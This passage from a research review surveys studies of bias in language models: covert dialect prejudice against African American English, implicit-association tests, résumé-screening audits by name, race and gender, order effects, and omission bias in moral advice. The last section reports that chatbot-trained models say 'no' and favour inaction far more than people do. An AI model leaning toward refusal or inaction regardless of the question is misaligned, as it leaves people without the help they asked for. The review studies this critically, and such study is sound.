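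They put each version into prompts such as "a person who says [tweet] tends to be" and recorded the probability of various next words. For each adjective x, they then calculated

q(x) = average of log [P(x after the African American English version) / P(x after the standard version)].

If "lazy" has a probability of 3% after the African American English version and 2% after the other, the ratio is 1.5 and the score, its natural logarithm, is 0.41. A positive score means the model links the word more strongly with African American English.

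The adjectives "most associated" with the dialect are the ones whose probability the dialect raises most, which aren't necessarily the most probable ones. "Lazy" could have the highest score of all even if the model gave "friendly" a far higher probability for both speakers.

The researchers also tested whether a general bias against non-standard writing could explain the results. Tests with Appalachian English and deliberately garbled text didn't support that explanation. Each of eight features of African American English, such as using "finna" for something about to happen, triggered the stereotypes by itself, and texts with more of these features triggered them more strongly.

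### Jobs, convictions and death sentences

The same score can measure how strongly a model links the dialect with an occupation. Across 84 occupations the average was −0.046, so African American English lowered the probability of a job title by about 4.5% on average (if the logarithm is natural). Hofmann and colleagues conclude that the models were less likely to link these speakers with any job. The models may instead have given every job title on the list less probability because other wording was more likely after an informal tweet.

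The ranking of the jobs is better evidence. Psychologist, professor and economist were among the occupations least associated with African American English, while cook, soldier, guard, singer and comedian were among the most associated. The researchers compared the strength of each job's association with Americans' ratings of its prestige on a scale from 1 to 9. The association explained 19% of the variation in prestige, and a job one standard deviation more associated with the dialect was rated about 0.4 points less prestigious.

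In two further experiments, the models judged imaginary defendants. The defendant was accused of an unspecified crime in one experiment and had committed first-degree murder in the other. The only evidence was a tweet, presented as the defendant's statement.

| Decision | African American English | Standard American English |
|---|---|---|
| Convict rather than acquit | 68.7% | 62.1% |
| Death rather than life in prison | 27.7% | 22.8% |

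To calculate these percentages, the researchers adjusted each outcome's probability for how probable the model rated it without any statement. Suppose a model gives "convicted" a probability of 70% with no statement and 65% after a tweet. Under the usual form of this adjustment, that counts as an acquittal, because the tweet made conviction less likely. So the 27.7% is roughly the share of tweets that moved the model towards a death sentence, not the share of defendants it would sentence to death.

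The gap between the dialects is still a sign of bias, since a tweet about bad dreams is irrelevant to a murder case. It appeared in every model tested except one small version of T5, which showed the opposite gap in death sentences. But the models had no real evidence for or against these defendants, so the experiment measured the effect of dialect where it is probably strongest.

### Older stereotypes and newer training

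Hofmann and colleagues used the Princeton Trilogy surveys as a baseline for stereotypes. The surveys asked Americans to pick the five adjectives that best described African Americans. "Ignorant", "lazy" and "stupid" were among the top five in 1933 and 1951. They were also among the five adjectives that GPT-2, RoBERTa and T5 associated most strongly with African American English. The models agreed most with the 1933 responses and less with those from each later survey, and their agreement with the 2012 responses was close to chance.

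The old surveys also included favourable stereotypes, such as "musical" and "religious", which the models left out. This helps explain how the models' adjectives could be less favourable overall than the ones people chose in 1933. The scoring method didn't guarantee that result, because it produced mostly favourable adjectives when the prompts used the words "Black" and "white" instead of dialect.

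Larger models predicted text in African American English better and showed less prejudice when the prompt named the group, but they showed more prejudice against the dialect. Perhaps a model that recognises a dialect more reliably also picks up more of what people associate with it.

To study the effect of training with human feedback, the researchers compared GPT-3, which was trained without it, with GPT-3.5. They rated each model's top adjectives from −2 (very unfavourable) to 2 (very favourable).

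| | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt names the group | 0.22 | 1.05 |
| Prompt uses the dialect | −1.15 | −1.03 |

As the researchers say, human feedback widened the gap between overt and covert stereotypes, from about 1.4 points to 2.1, but only because the answers about the named group improved. The covert stereotypes stayed about the same, and the small change in their favourability could easily be chance. The comparison covers only one pair of models, so it is weak evidence about human feedback in general.

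Hofmann and colleagues have a plausible explanation. Developers know about open racism, so they filter it out of the pretraining text and train models not to produce it. But common post-training datasets contain no examples that teach a model to treat speakers of the two dialects equally.

### African American English in the training text

If models learn these stereotypes from text, the contents of their training corpora matter. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) examined 12 public pretraining corpora, including C4, on which T5 was trained. An automated classifier identified African American English in 0.07% of documents in C4, 0.12% in Dolma and 0.007% in RedPajama.

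These figures are rough. Three native speakers of the dialect checked a sample from C4 and found dialect features in fewer than half of the texts the classifier had flagged. Some of the others were lists of search terms and rappers' names. The classifier can also miss a few lines of dialect in a longer text, because it labels whole documents.

The three readers judged that 51% of the texts they did recognise as the dialect were probably not written by a native speaker. Most of those didn't seem to be written by a human, and others were advertisements, such as one with the line "Ball out by clicking the link below". About 12% of the documents the classifier flagged in C4 shared phrases with hip-hop lyrics, which are real uses of the dialect but not how people usually talk.

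The readers also rated 24.5% of the texts as reinforcing stereotypes and 28.9% as inappropriate for a model to write. These figures are much less reliable because the readers hardly agreed on either question.

Filtering makes the dialect even rarer. Developers use automated filters to remove text that is toxic, low-quality or in the wrong language. Thirteen of 16 such filters were more likely to discard African American English than the English associated with white Americans. Filters meant to protect people from offensive text can therefore also remove those people's ordinary writing.

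A model that learned accurately from such text could form a distorted picture of the dialect's speakers without amplifying any bias in the text. Deas and colleagues measured how common and how authentic the dialect is, but not what the text implies about its speakers. To test whether T5 is more biased than its text, a researcher could find passages in C4 that quote the dialect, count the adjectives that writers apply to the speakers, do the same for quotations in standard English, and compare the resulting ratios with T5's own, but neither team did this.

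### Sorting words between Julia and Ben

Bai and colleagues based their first test on the Implicit Association Test, which measures how quickly people pair words with groups. They tested eight models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, on 21 stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health. For gender and careers, the prompt contains a shuffled list of words such as "wedding" and "office" and asks the model to write "Julia" or "Ben" after each one. The score is

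bias = (share of Julia's words that are about home) + (share of Ben's words that are about work) − 1.

The score runs from −1 to 1, and zero means no association. In one example, GPT-4 divided 14 school subjects between "girl" and "boy". Five of the girl's seven subjects were in the arts and humanities, and five of the boy's seven were in science and mathematics, so the score is 5/7 + 5/7 − 1, or 0.43. In another, GPT-4 assigned all eight pleasant words to "white" and all eight unpleasant words to "black", for the maximum score of 1.

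A model with only a mild bias can give 16 stereotyped answers out of 16, because the answers aren't independent. The model writes them in a single reply, where each answer can depend on those before it, and if the list has two obvious kinds of words, the model may sort them by kind. Suppose the first answer has a 60% chance of matching the stereotype and the rest follow the same pattern. Then 60% of replies score 1 and 40% score −1, for an average of 0.2. The average over many replies is therefore a much better measure of the bias than any single reply.

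On average, the models showed an association for 19 of the 21 stereotypes, with Asian and Hispanic names the exceptions. Associations about race were the strongest, and larger models tended to have stronger associations. For sexual orientation, the models favoured the minority.

The researchers warn against comparing these scores with people's, because reaction times and written answers measure different things. The test therefore can't show whether the models are more biased than people.

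### Why comparing two people reveals more

The second test measures whether the same associations appear in the model's decisions. In one version, the model writes short profiles of Julia and Ben, a young married couple, and then decides which of them should lead a workshop on weddings and which should lead one on management. GPT-4 was more likely to give the management workshop to Ben. When it had to match a Black and a white candidate to jobs as a secretary and an executive, it more often recommended the white candidate for the executive job.

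The score is the share of decisions that go against the disadvantaged group, so equal treatment gives 0.5. Scores differed from 0.5 for 19 of the 21 stereotypes, and the models again favoured gay people. If each of the roughly 26,500 decisions counted as one observation, the significance test across all models implies an average score of about 0.61. Scores varied a lot between models and topics. The models refused to answer about 20% of the time.

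Some of this bias may arise before the decision, because the model writes the profiles itself. It could describe Ben as a manager and Julia as an event planner, and then choose sensibly based on those descriptions. The test doesn't separate bias in the profiles from bias in the choice.

Bai and colleagues also had GPT-4 write one profile at a time and answer yes or no. In 91% of cases it agreed that female students should study science, and in 100% it agreed that they should study humanities. A yes to one person doesn't rule out a yes to another, so small differences can stay hidden. Suppose a model rates Ben's suitability for the management workshop at 80 and Julia's at 75, and says yes to anyone above 50. It accepts both when it judges them separately, but picks Ben every time if it has to choose one.

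As in a paired audit, this makes a small bias easy to detect but also makes it look larger. The harm depends on what people use the model for. If an employer asks for every applicant who meets a standard, the model may give a fair list even if it would rank the same applicants with bias.

Judging people alone didn't hide everything, though. These are the shares of assignments that GPT-4 agreed to.

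| | Favourable assignment | Unfavourable assignment |
|---|---|---|
| Disadvantaged group | 97% | 85% |
| Other group | 93% | 59% |

GPT-4 treated the groups almost identically when giving favourable assignments. But it was 26 points more likely to give an unfavourable assignment to someone from a disadvantaged group, which is a large gap for a test that supposedly conceals bias.

Bai and colleagues suggest that comparisons may reveal more bias because human feedback also consists of comparisons between answers, and training on it could have amplified biases from pretraining. The sharpening formula for preference training shows how this could happen, but they didn't test this explanation.

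### From associations to treatment

To test whether biased associations lead to biased decisions, Bai and colleagues had GPT-4 sort the words and make the decision in one prompt. An increase of 1 in the association score multiplied the odds of a discriminatory decision by 2.68. If a model with a score of zero made discriminatory decisions half the time, a model with a score of 1 would make them 73% of the time.

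This link may be stronger than it would be in ordinary use. GPT-4 had just written "Julia" next to "wedding" when it chose who should lead the wedding workshop, so it may have been staying consistent with its last answer. The researchers also acknowledge that the decisions closely matched the word lists, which may make the decisions less realistic.

*Bias Transmission in Large Language Models* (Morehouse, Pan and colleagues, 2024) found no such link in a more practical task. GPT-4 strongly associated surgeons with men and nurses with women, as people do. Yet it wrote equally strong cover letters for male and female applicants and, unlike people, evaluated information written by men and women equally.

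These findings are compatible because a cover letter contains evidence about the applicant, but the only evidence about whether Julia or Ben knows more about management is what the model made up. A strong score on a word test is a reason to check a model's decisions for bias, but it doesn't show that they are biased.

### Tests on newer models

The prejudice against African American English persists in much newer models. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (Törnberg, 2026) tested 19 of them, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Törnberg wrote 15 short introductions and 20 messages in both dialects and asked the models yes-or-no questions about these texts.

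| Question | Average change in "yes" answers for African American English | Models that changed in this direction |
|---|---|---|
| Is the tone professional? | −77 points | 19 of 19 |
| Is the speaker educated? | −69 points | 19 of 19 |
| Is the speaker hireable? | −31 points | 19 of 19 |
| Is the speaker intelligent? | −18 points | 16 of 19 |

The first result is the largest but perhaps the weakest evidence of bias, because "professional tone" partly means following the conventions of standard English. The judgements about hiring and intelligence are harder to defend. A drop of 31 points is equivalent to between four and five of the 15 introductions changing from yes to no. Törnberg used greedy decoding where possible, which may have made the differences larger.

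When a name suggested the person's race instead, all 19 models rated people with Black or Arab names as slightly more hireable than people with white names. Törnberg suggests that developers have overcorrected the bias that is easiest to audit and left the dialect bias uncorrected. This fits the explanation Hofmann and colleagues gave for older models, but neither study tested it by changing a model's training.

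Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, reused the original 2,019 pairs of tweets. They had Llama 3.1 8B, DeepSeek-V3 and a small GPT-4 model rate the tweets for 12 traits, such as politeness and laziness. The gap between the dialects was larger when a model rated both versions together than when it rated each alone, in line with Bai and colleagues' results. Other versions of Llama didn't show this increase consistently. "Amplifies" in the title refers to the difference between these two ways of asking, not to a comparison with the training text.

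Naming the dialect in the prompt made the bias worse. The researchers present this as contradicting Hofmann and colleagues, who found that models gave more favourable answers when the prompt named a racial group. But those prompts included no tweet, whereas the new ones named the dialect of a tweet that the model was rating. Post-training may have taught models to speak well of Black people without teaching them to rate a piece of writing fairly.

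Kondapally and colleagues also tried to remove the bias by training models to give both versions of a tweet the same score. This narrowed the gap for some traits when the models rated tweets one at a time, but the improvement didn't reliably extend to comparisons between tweets.

Models can differ considerably in how much dialect affects their decisions. In *Analysis Of Linguistic Stereotypes in Single and Multi-Agent Generative AI Architectures*, Ullasci, Rondina and colleagues (2026) asked three models whether the writer of a sentence was a janitor or a software engineer. Claude Haiku 4.5 chose janitor for 14 of 15 sentences in African American English and 8 of 15 in standard English. Llama 3.2 chose janitor for three sentences in African American English and one in standard English, and Phi-4 Mini chose it for two in each. With so few sentences, only Claude Haiku's result suggests a real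 difference between the dialects. The sentence pairs are also imperfectly matched, because one of the "standard" sentences contains "ain't".

Telling Claude Haiku to ignore dialect raised the number of software engineers among the speakers of African American English from one to six. Asking Llama to reason step by step about possible bias made it more biased. It then trusted the writer with an important task for 14 of 15 standard sentences but only two of 15 in African American English, compared with 11 and seven before. Having a second copy of the model criticise the answer and a third revise it produced the smallest gap in all three models. However, another language model scored the bias, and it may share the prejudice it was supposed to detect.

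None of these newer studies repeated the experiments on convictions and death sentences, and the newest models they tested date from 2025.

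## Résumé screening, where the direction of bias has reversed

Economists test employers for discrimination by sending them job applications that differ only in the applicant's name. Researchers now run the same kind of test on language models, and in many recent tests the models slightly favoured women or applicants with Black names. A model that does this isn't amplifying past hiring patterns, although it may still have learned the preference from text.

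In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) gave fourteen models from 2023 to 2026 the same test. The one model from 2023 favoured white names and men, but most later ones favoured Black names and women. Other audits show that the size of such a bias depends heavily on whether the model answers yes or no, gives a score or picks between candidates.

### Counting the pairs with different outcomes

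Gao and colleagues took 6,006 real advertisements for entry-level jobs in the United States and created four pairs of applicants for each, for a total of 24,024 pairs. The two applicants in a pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, but one had a distinctively white name and the other a distinctively Black one. Using greedy decoding, the model judged each applicant separately and answered "yes" or "no" to a phone interview. The prompt included the employer, job title, location and date.

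The callback gap is the share of applicants with white names who get a "yes" minus the share of applicants with Black names who do. The baseline is equal treatment, so an unbiased model would have a gap of about zero. A pair in which both applicants get the same answer adds equally to both shares and cancels out, which leaves

callback gap = (pairs with a "yes" only for the white name − pairs with a "yes" only for the Black name) / all pairs.

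GPT-3.5-turbo, OpenAI's model from 2023, gave both applicants the same answer in 94% of the 24,024 pairs. In the other 1,396, it answered yes only for the applicant with the white name 953 times and only for the applicant with the Black name 443 times. The gap is (953 − 443) / 24,024, or 2.12 percentage points in favour of white names.

The pairs with different outcomes also show whether a gap could be due to chance. If the names made no difference, the 1,396 pairs would split like coin tosses, about 698 each way. Chance would produce a split more lopsided than 735 to 661 only about one time in 20, and the real split was far more lopsided than that.

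This table shows seven of the fourteen models. The gender gaps come from a separate set of 48,048 pairs that differed in gender but not race.

| Model | "Yes" only for the white name | "Yes" only for the Black name | Race gap, in points | Gender gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo (2023) | 953 | 443 | 2.12 for white names | 1.92 for men |
| Claude 3 Haiku (2024) | 1,099 | 1,183 | not significant | 5.80 for women |
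| Llama 3.1 8B (2024) | 1,460 | 2,183 | 3.01 for Black names | 0.84 for women |
| GPT-4o-mini (2024) | 381 | 527 | 0.61 for Black names | 1.85 for women |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 (2025) | 985 | 1,234 | 1.04 for Black names | 2.12 for women |
| GLM-5.1 (2026) | 511 | 895 | 1.60 for Black names | 0.67 for women |
| GPT-5.4-mini (2026) | 871 | 904 | not significant | not significant |

Of the thirteen models released from 2024 onwards, nine significantly favoured Black names and four had no significant gap. Two of the nine results are no longer significant under a stricter standard that accounts for testing fourteen models at once. On gender, ten of twelve later models favoured women and two had no significant gap.

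A model with a gap near zero may still respond to names. In 1,775 pairs, GPT-5.4-mini accepted one applicant and rejected the other, although both had the same qualifications and applied for the same job. GPT-3.5-turbo did this in fewer pairs, but GPT-5.4-mini's differences went almost equally in both directions. GPT-5.4-mini may have responded to particular names, or it may sometimes give different answers to the same question, which can happen even with greedy decoding.

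### Compared with real employers

Gao and colleagues modelled their audit on a field experiment in which Kline, Rose and Walters sent more than 83,000 invented applications to 108 large American companies (*Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, 2022). Within 30 days, employers contacted 25.1% of the applicants with white names and 23.0% of those with Black names. These rates provide a baseline for human decisions.

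Kline and colleagues' main estimate of the employers' gap is 2.1 points, almost the same as GPT-3.5-turbo's 2.12, so in percentage points the model matched the employers' bias and did not amplify it. Gao and colleagues conclude that the model's gap was larger, but they put the employers' gap at 1.6 points. That figure appears in one of Kline and colleagues' calculations, for a reference group of men under 40 without an associate degree.

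The comparison changes when it is made in odds. GPT-3.5-turbo said yes to 91% of applicants. It rejected about 10% of applicants with Black names and 8% of those with white names, so the odds of a callback were about 1.3 times as high with a white name. For employers, who contacted about a quarter of applicants, the odds were only 1.12 times as high. Whether the model amplified employers' bias therefore depends on the scale. Neither scale corrects for the fact that the model could say yes to everybody and employers couldn't.

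The models' gender results don't match the employers'. Kline and colleagues found no average difference between men and women, and their data rule out an average gap of more than about 0.6 points. Some companies favoured men and others favoured women, and these preferences roughly cancelled out. GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.92 points, so it wasn't reproducing these employers' average behaviour. The later models therefore reversed a bias that GPT-3.5-turbo had but the employers, on average, did not.

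### How well the reversal holds up

Only one of the fourteen models, GPT-3.5-turbo, dates from 2023, so the evidence for the earlier direction of bias comes from that model alone. Other audits of the same model got a different result. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier benchmark, JobFair, in which GPT-3.5 was biased against men in all three industries tested. The exact versions may differ, but even this model's direction of bias seems to have depended on the audit.

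In the literature as a whole, the direction of bias doesn't divide neatly by year either. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) lists one study from 2023 that already found models favouring women and minorities, and several from 2024 that found penalties for minorities. In all of these studies, the models judged applicants one at a time, as they did in Gao and colleagues' study.

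Gao and colleagues suggest that models moved from favouring white names to favouring Black ones and then towards neutrality as developers' methods matured. The evidence for the shift towards neutrality comes mostly from GPT-5.4-mini. The other three models from 2026 all significantly favoured Black names.

They also report that the race and gender gaps are correlated across models, which they take as a sign of a common cause in post-training. Calculated from their published figures, the correlation is about 0.3 across the thirteen models with both results, but slightly below zero when the oldest, GPT-3.5-turbo, is left out. Claude 3 Haiku had by far the largest preference for women and no significant race gap, while Llama 3.1 8B had the largest preference for Black names and only a modest one for women. If post-training caused these preferences, it probably did so in different ways in different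 models.

Still, other researchers have found the newer direction of bias with different materials. In *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2024) changed the names and pronouns in applications and found moderate race and gender disparities that barely depended on how they framed the task. The study's eleven models rated women and racial minorities slightly above white men, according to a summary by Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine.

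### Race and gender together

A race gap that averages over men and women can hide opposite effects. If a model favoured Black women by two points and penalised Black men by two points, its overall race gap would be zero. Gao and colleagues don't report their race gaps separately for men and women.

An, Huang and colleagues, in *Measuring gender and racial biases in large language models* (2025), looked for such combinations in several models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o. According to an earlier version, *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models* (2024), they randomly assigned names that signal race and gender to résumés and had the model score each résumé from 0 to 100. The researchers report in VoxDev's *AI in hiring* that the models favoured women but disadvantaged Black men with identical qualifications. A reversal that helps women and Black applicants on average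 could therefore still leave Black men worse off.

This pattern also differs from the employers'. In the experiment by Kline and colleagues, the penalty for a Black name was about 1.4 points larger for women than for men. If models had simply learned and amplified those employers' bias, Black women should have fared worst.

*Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) compared résumés with names to the same résumés without names, and found that the direction of the bias depended on the model, the kind of résumé, and the combination of race and gender. In an exploratory result, for example, one version of Gemini penalised only Black men in applications for a human resources job.

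### Choosing between two candidates

In *Gender and Positional Biases in LLM-Based Hiring Decisions*, Rozado (2025) gave 22 models a job description and two CVs from the same profession, one under a man's name and one under a woman's, and asked which candidate was better qualified. Rozado then repeated each comparison with the names swapped, so that any difference between the CVs cancelled out. Across 70 professions, the models chose the woman 56.9% of the time, and every model favoured women.

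When the same models scored CVs one at a time, the preference nearly vanished. Women averaged 8.65 out of 10 and men 8.61. Bai and colleagues found the same contrast between judging Julia and Ben separately and choosing one of them.

The order of the CVs mattered more than gender. The models chose the candidate listed first 63.5% of the time. The odds were 1.32 to 1 in favor of women and 1.74 to 1 in favor of the first candidate. If the two effects multiply, a woman is chosen about 70% of the time when listed first (odds of 1.32 × 1.74, or 2.3) but about 43% of the time when listed second (odds of 1.32 / 1.74, or 0.76). The models would then choose mostly men if an employer always listed the men first.

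*Fairness in AI Decisions About People* (Rozado, 2026) extended the experiment to other choices. When being chosen was good for the person, as with a promotion or a mortgage, 20 models picked the woman 56.4% of the time. When it was bad, as with a layoff or an eviction, they picked the man only 51.3% of the time. A general tendency to favour women should have affected both kinds of choice about equally. The difference may be because the models have two separate tendencies, one to treat women better and one to name the woman when they have to name somebody. These would add up for promotions and mostly cancel out for layoffs.

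Ethnicity had much less effect. Even when the documents stated each person's ethnicity, the models picked white candidates for good outcomes only very slightly less often. When names were the only sign of ethnicity, there was no clear difference.

### Order can outweigh qualifications

Rozado's CVs were about equally strong, so preferring the first one did little harm to the quality of the choice. In *Can AI Judge You?*, Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) tested the effect of order on résumés that were known to differ in strength. For each of 14 jobs in India, they wrote a résumé with exactly the required qualifications, then made weaker versions by removing up to three of them and stronger versions by adding up to three desirable extras.

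All four models chose the stronger résumé more often when it came second. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Nemotron-3-Ultra usually chose even the weaker résumé when it came second. When the models had to choose one of four résumés, they were most likely to choose the strongest when it came last.

The models in one study favoured the first candidate and those in the other favoured the last. The studies used different models, prompts and résumés, and neither study explains the direction of its models' preference. An employer can't correct for the effect by assuming it always runs one way, but can compare each pair in both orders and treat a changed answer as a tie.

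Roy and colleagues found little sign of bias from names. They had models score the same résumés under 80 Indian names, half with surnames from groups that the Indian constitution protects because of caste or tribe, and found no significant difference between the two halves. Three of the models also showed no significant difference between names associated with different American ethnic groups. Nemotron did show a difference, giving one surgeon's résumé a median score of 78 under Hispanic men's names and 85 under South Asian women's names.

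Changing the name still moved individual scores a lot. GPT-OSS-120B gave the same résumé 55 under the name "Pooja Nadar" and 78 under "Pooja Duraisamy". This shows how much an irrelevant change can affect one applicant even when the group averages are equal. It isn't evidence of caste bias, because the researchers chose the example after seeing the results, and other examples went the opposite way.

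### How the form of the answer changes the result

A yes-or-no answer hides most differences between applicants. In the study by Roy and colleagues, removing three required qualifications from a software engineer's résumé lowered MiniMax-M3's average score from 72.0 to 59.5, but the model shortlisted both versions every time. For every model, removing three qualifications lowered the score in at least 13 of the 14 jobs, but it lowered the shortlisting rate in only two to 12 jobs, depending on the model.

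A small bias, such as the effect of a name, changes decisions only in close cases, which here are applicants just below the model's cutoff. Suppose a model in effect scores applicants from 0 to 100 and accepts everyone above 60, and a Black name adds one point. If 3% of applicants would otherwise score within a point below the cutoff, the callback gap is three percentage points. If only 0.3% would, the gap is 0.3 percentage points. The bias is the same in both cases, so the callback gap depends on the share of close cases as well as the strength of the bias.

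Scores avoid this problem, but reporting them in standard deviations can make a small difference look large, as it probably did with GPT-4o's ratings of Putin. If a model gives one group an average of 81 out of 100 and the other 80, and the scores within each group have a standard deviation of 0.5, the one-point difference is two standard deviations. *Fairness Is Not Enough* found effects of more than two standard deviations and attributes the largest partly to models that gave nearly the same score every time.

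Vohra and Ravikiran compared the formats directly by testing five recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, on hiring, lending and medical triage. In each field, the models judged 12 applications under 40 full names by scoring them from 1 to 5, answering yes or no, and ranking four applicants with ties allowed. The researchers found no significant difference in any of the 36 comparisons by race or gender after correcting for the number of comparisons.

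In hiring, the models scored applicants with Black names about 0.05 points higher than those with white names, and the rates of "yes" differed by 0.2 percentage points. Gao and colleagues found larger gaps, although one model, Qwen3.5-397B, appears in both studies. The number of applications may explain the difference. The newer study used only 12 for hiring, so there may have been hardly any near a model's cutoff, where a name could change the answer. Gao and colleagues used thousands of advertisements and so had many more close cases. The newer result is good evidence against a large bias in these models, but weaker evidence against a gap of one or two points among a real employer's applicants.

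When the models ranked four applications and could declare ties, they tied them every time if the applications were identical except for names that signalled race. They did the same when the only difference was a hobby or a neighbourhood. A tie is the right answer for identical applications, so these results don't prove that the models were hiding a preference. But when asked what such a request was for, the models described it as a test of fairness or bias 89% of the time.

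The researchers therefore also had the models rank applications of different quality, rotating the names so that every group had equally strong applications overall. The models described only 2% of these requests as bias tests and ranked the applicants without ties. Race still made no significant difference, while being listed first improved an applicant's rank by about a tenth of a place. That was larger than any measured effect of race or gender, but the difference could be due to chance.

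One of their side tests shows how easily an audit can go wrong. A flaw in the schedule that matched names to applications gave the Black names weaker applications, so those names seemed to lower the score by 0.32 points under a reworded instruction. When the researchers compared scores for the same applications, the difference fell to 0.01.

### Turning off the reasoning

Most of these results come from models that answered without reasoning first. Gao and colleagues suppressed hidden reasoning in the newer OpenAI models, and Vohra and Ravikiran suppressed it wherever the software allowed, but an employer may well leave it on.

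When Vohra and Ravikiran let two models reason before scoring the hiring applications, the advantage for Black names fell from 0.075 points to 0.009. The uncertainty ranges of the two figures overlap, so reasoning may not have caused the drop. Rozado found no consistent difference between reasoning models and others in their preference for women, and in the experiments by Liu and colleagues, reasoning didn't reduce demographic bias in decisions about individuals. Reasoning therefore can't be assumed to remove a bias, and the results of an audit without reasoning may not apply to a system that uses it.

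### Where a reversed bias could come from

The later models lean in the opposite direction from employers, so they don't amplify the racial bias in employers' decisions. But none of these studies measured the training text, which isn't just a record of hiring decisions and includes advice on fair recruitment, company statements about diversity and articles condemning discrimination. Rozado suggests that models could learn to favour some groups from such material during pretraining. If so, a preference for Black names could reproduce a preference in part of the text, or even amplify it.

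The more common explanation is that developers overcorrected in post-training. Hoffstedde and colleagues mention this possibility, and their experiment gives it some support. They had five models score 60 Japanese-style résumés under Japanese names. Women scored 0.16 points higher on a ten-point scale, although they hold only about 11% of managerial positions in Japan, so the models evidently weren't copying Japanese hiring. However, the researchers had converted the résumés from an English-language collection, and pretraining text in other languages could also explain the result.

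A 2024 University of Washington study found bias in the older direction in embedding models, which turn a résumé and a job description into lists of numbers and rank résumés by how similar the numbers are. These models favoured white-associated names 85% of the time and female-associated names only 11% of the time. Developers train them to measure similarity, not to behave as helpful assistants, so this result is what one would expect if assistant training caused the reversal. But embedding models also do a different task, which could explain the result instead.

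Törnberg also suggested overcorrection as the reason models favour Black names but not African American English. Rozado's results show how overcorrection is compatible with Yahia and colleagues' finding that stereotype scores stayed stable through post-training. In the version published in 2026, the models favoured women more strongly in professions where more women work, with a correlation of 0.48. Carpentry was the only one of the 70 professions without a significant preference for women. The models seem to have kept the old stereotypes about who does which job and also gained a preference for women.

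Gao and colleagues can't tell these explanations apart, because their fourteen models differ in size, developer, pretraining text and post-training all at once. Researchers could run a cleaner test on an open model such as OLMo. They could show the same pairs of applicants to its base model and to the version from each stage of post-training, and compare the probabilities of "yes" and "no", which even a base model can supply. If the preference for Black names appeared only after a particular stage, they could search that stage's training examples for applicants with Black and white names, and count how often the preferred answer favoured each.

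## Choices more biased than people's: moral dilemmas and invented groups

Few résumé audits give human recruiters the same test as the models, but two experiments on other kinds of decision did give both the same task, with people's decisions as the baseline. In one, models facing moral dilemmas favoured doing nothing more strongly than people did. In the other, models hiring for a fictional town sorted invented groups into different jobs more sharply than people did. The first bias seems to come from post-training, and the second mostly formed during the task, so neither looks like a simple copy of the pretraining text.

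### Preferring inaction and answering "no"

Omission bias is a preference for harm from doing nothing over equal harm from acting. *OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that advises going ahead with an already scheduled operation but advises against scheduling the same operation for the same patient.

*Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) is the published version of the study that Marin-Llobet and colleagues cite. It reports this bias in models and also a simpler one. Most of the models tended to answer "no" however the question was worded. A single question can't tell the two biases apart, because "no" usually also means doing nothing.

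404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* illustrates the difference with a roommate who needs help at the time of an important call. This table shows the answers that three simple rules would produce for four versions of the question.

| Question | Always help the roommate | Always carry on as before | Always answer "no" |
|---|---|---|---|
| You are on the call. Do you leave it to help? | yes | no | no |
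| You are on the call. Do you stay on it? | no | yes | no |
| You are with your roommate. Do you leave to join the call? | no | no | no |
| You are with your roommate. Do you stay? | yes | yes | no |

The first two questions would not be enough, because someone who thinks the call matters more would answer them the same way as someone who prefers inaction.

### How far the models went beyond people

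The researchers tested GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1 Instruct. The models either gave advice or answered as if they were taking part in the study. In the first experiment, the models and 285 Americans responded to 13 moral dilemmas, such as whether to allow assisted suicide, and nine problems that set self-interest against the common good, such as whether to save water in a drought. In the moral dilemmas, the models endorsed inaction more often than people did.

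A second experiment, with 474 people and reworded dilemmas, again showed the omission bias and also showed the tendency to answer "no". An earlier version of the paper, *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making*, reports that GPT-4o was an exception to the latter. A third experiment, with 491 people, used everyday conflicts adapted from a Reddit forum where users ask whether they behaved badly. According to 404 Media, the gap between "yes" and "no" averaged 4.6 percentage points for people and ranged from 9.8 to 33.7 points for the four models.

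The models' preference for inaction had a very large effect in questions about helping others. People chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether or not it required them to act. The models also chose it about half the time when it required action, but 99.25% of the time when it meant carrying on as before. This suggests that they had two preferences of similar strength, one for altruism and one for inaction, which cancel out when helping requires action and add up when it doesn't. A rate of 99.25% is odds of about 132 to 1. If the two preferences multiply the odds and all the questions are alike, each contributes odds of about 11.5 to 1, the square root of 132. The models would then follow either preference alone about 92% of the time.

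In the moral dilemmas, the models amplified a bias that people also have. The models' tendency to answer "no" is harder to describe as amplification, because Cheung and colleagues did not find it in people.

Whether omission bias is a mistake is debatable, since many people think causing harm is worse than allowing it. Advising somebody both not to leave the call and not to stay on it is much harder to defend.

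### Chatbot training as the source

In a fourth experiment, the researchers compared three versions of Llama 3.1: the base model, the version trained for use as a chatbot, and Centaur, a version trained on data from psychology experiments (Dolan, 2025, *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice*). The chatbot version showed both biases strongly, and the other two did not. Maier, one of the researchers, told Dolan that training the model to behave as the company and its users wanted had caused the biases.

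The base model's result is weak evidence by itself, because a model that can't follow the question and answers almost at random would also show no bias. Centaur is a better comparison, since its extra training involved answering such questions. But it learned from people's choices, so it isn't surprising that it had no bias that people lack. The two results suggest that the kind of post-training matters, but they come from one family of models.

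This is compatible with Itzhak and colleagues' finding that pretraining shapes cognitive biases more than SFT does, because SFT still greatly enlarged one of the biases they studied. Preference training could also enlarge a bias. If raters slightly prefer cautious advice, sharpening could make the model give it consistently, though the experiment didn't test this.

### Newer models

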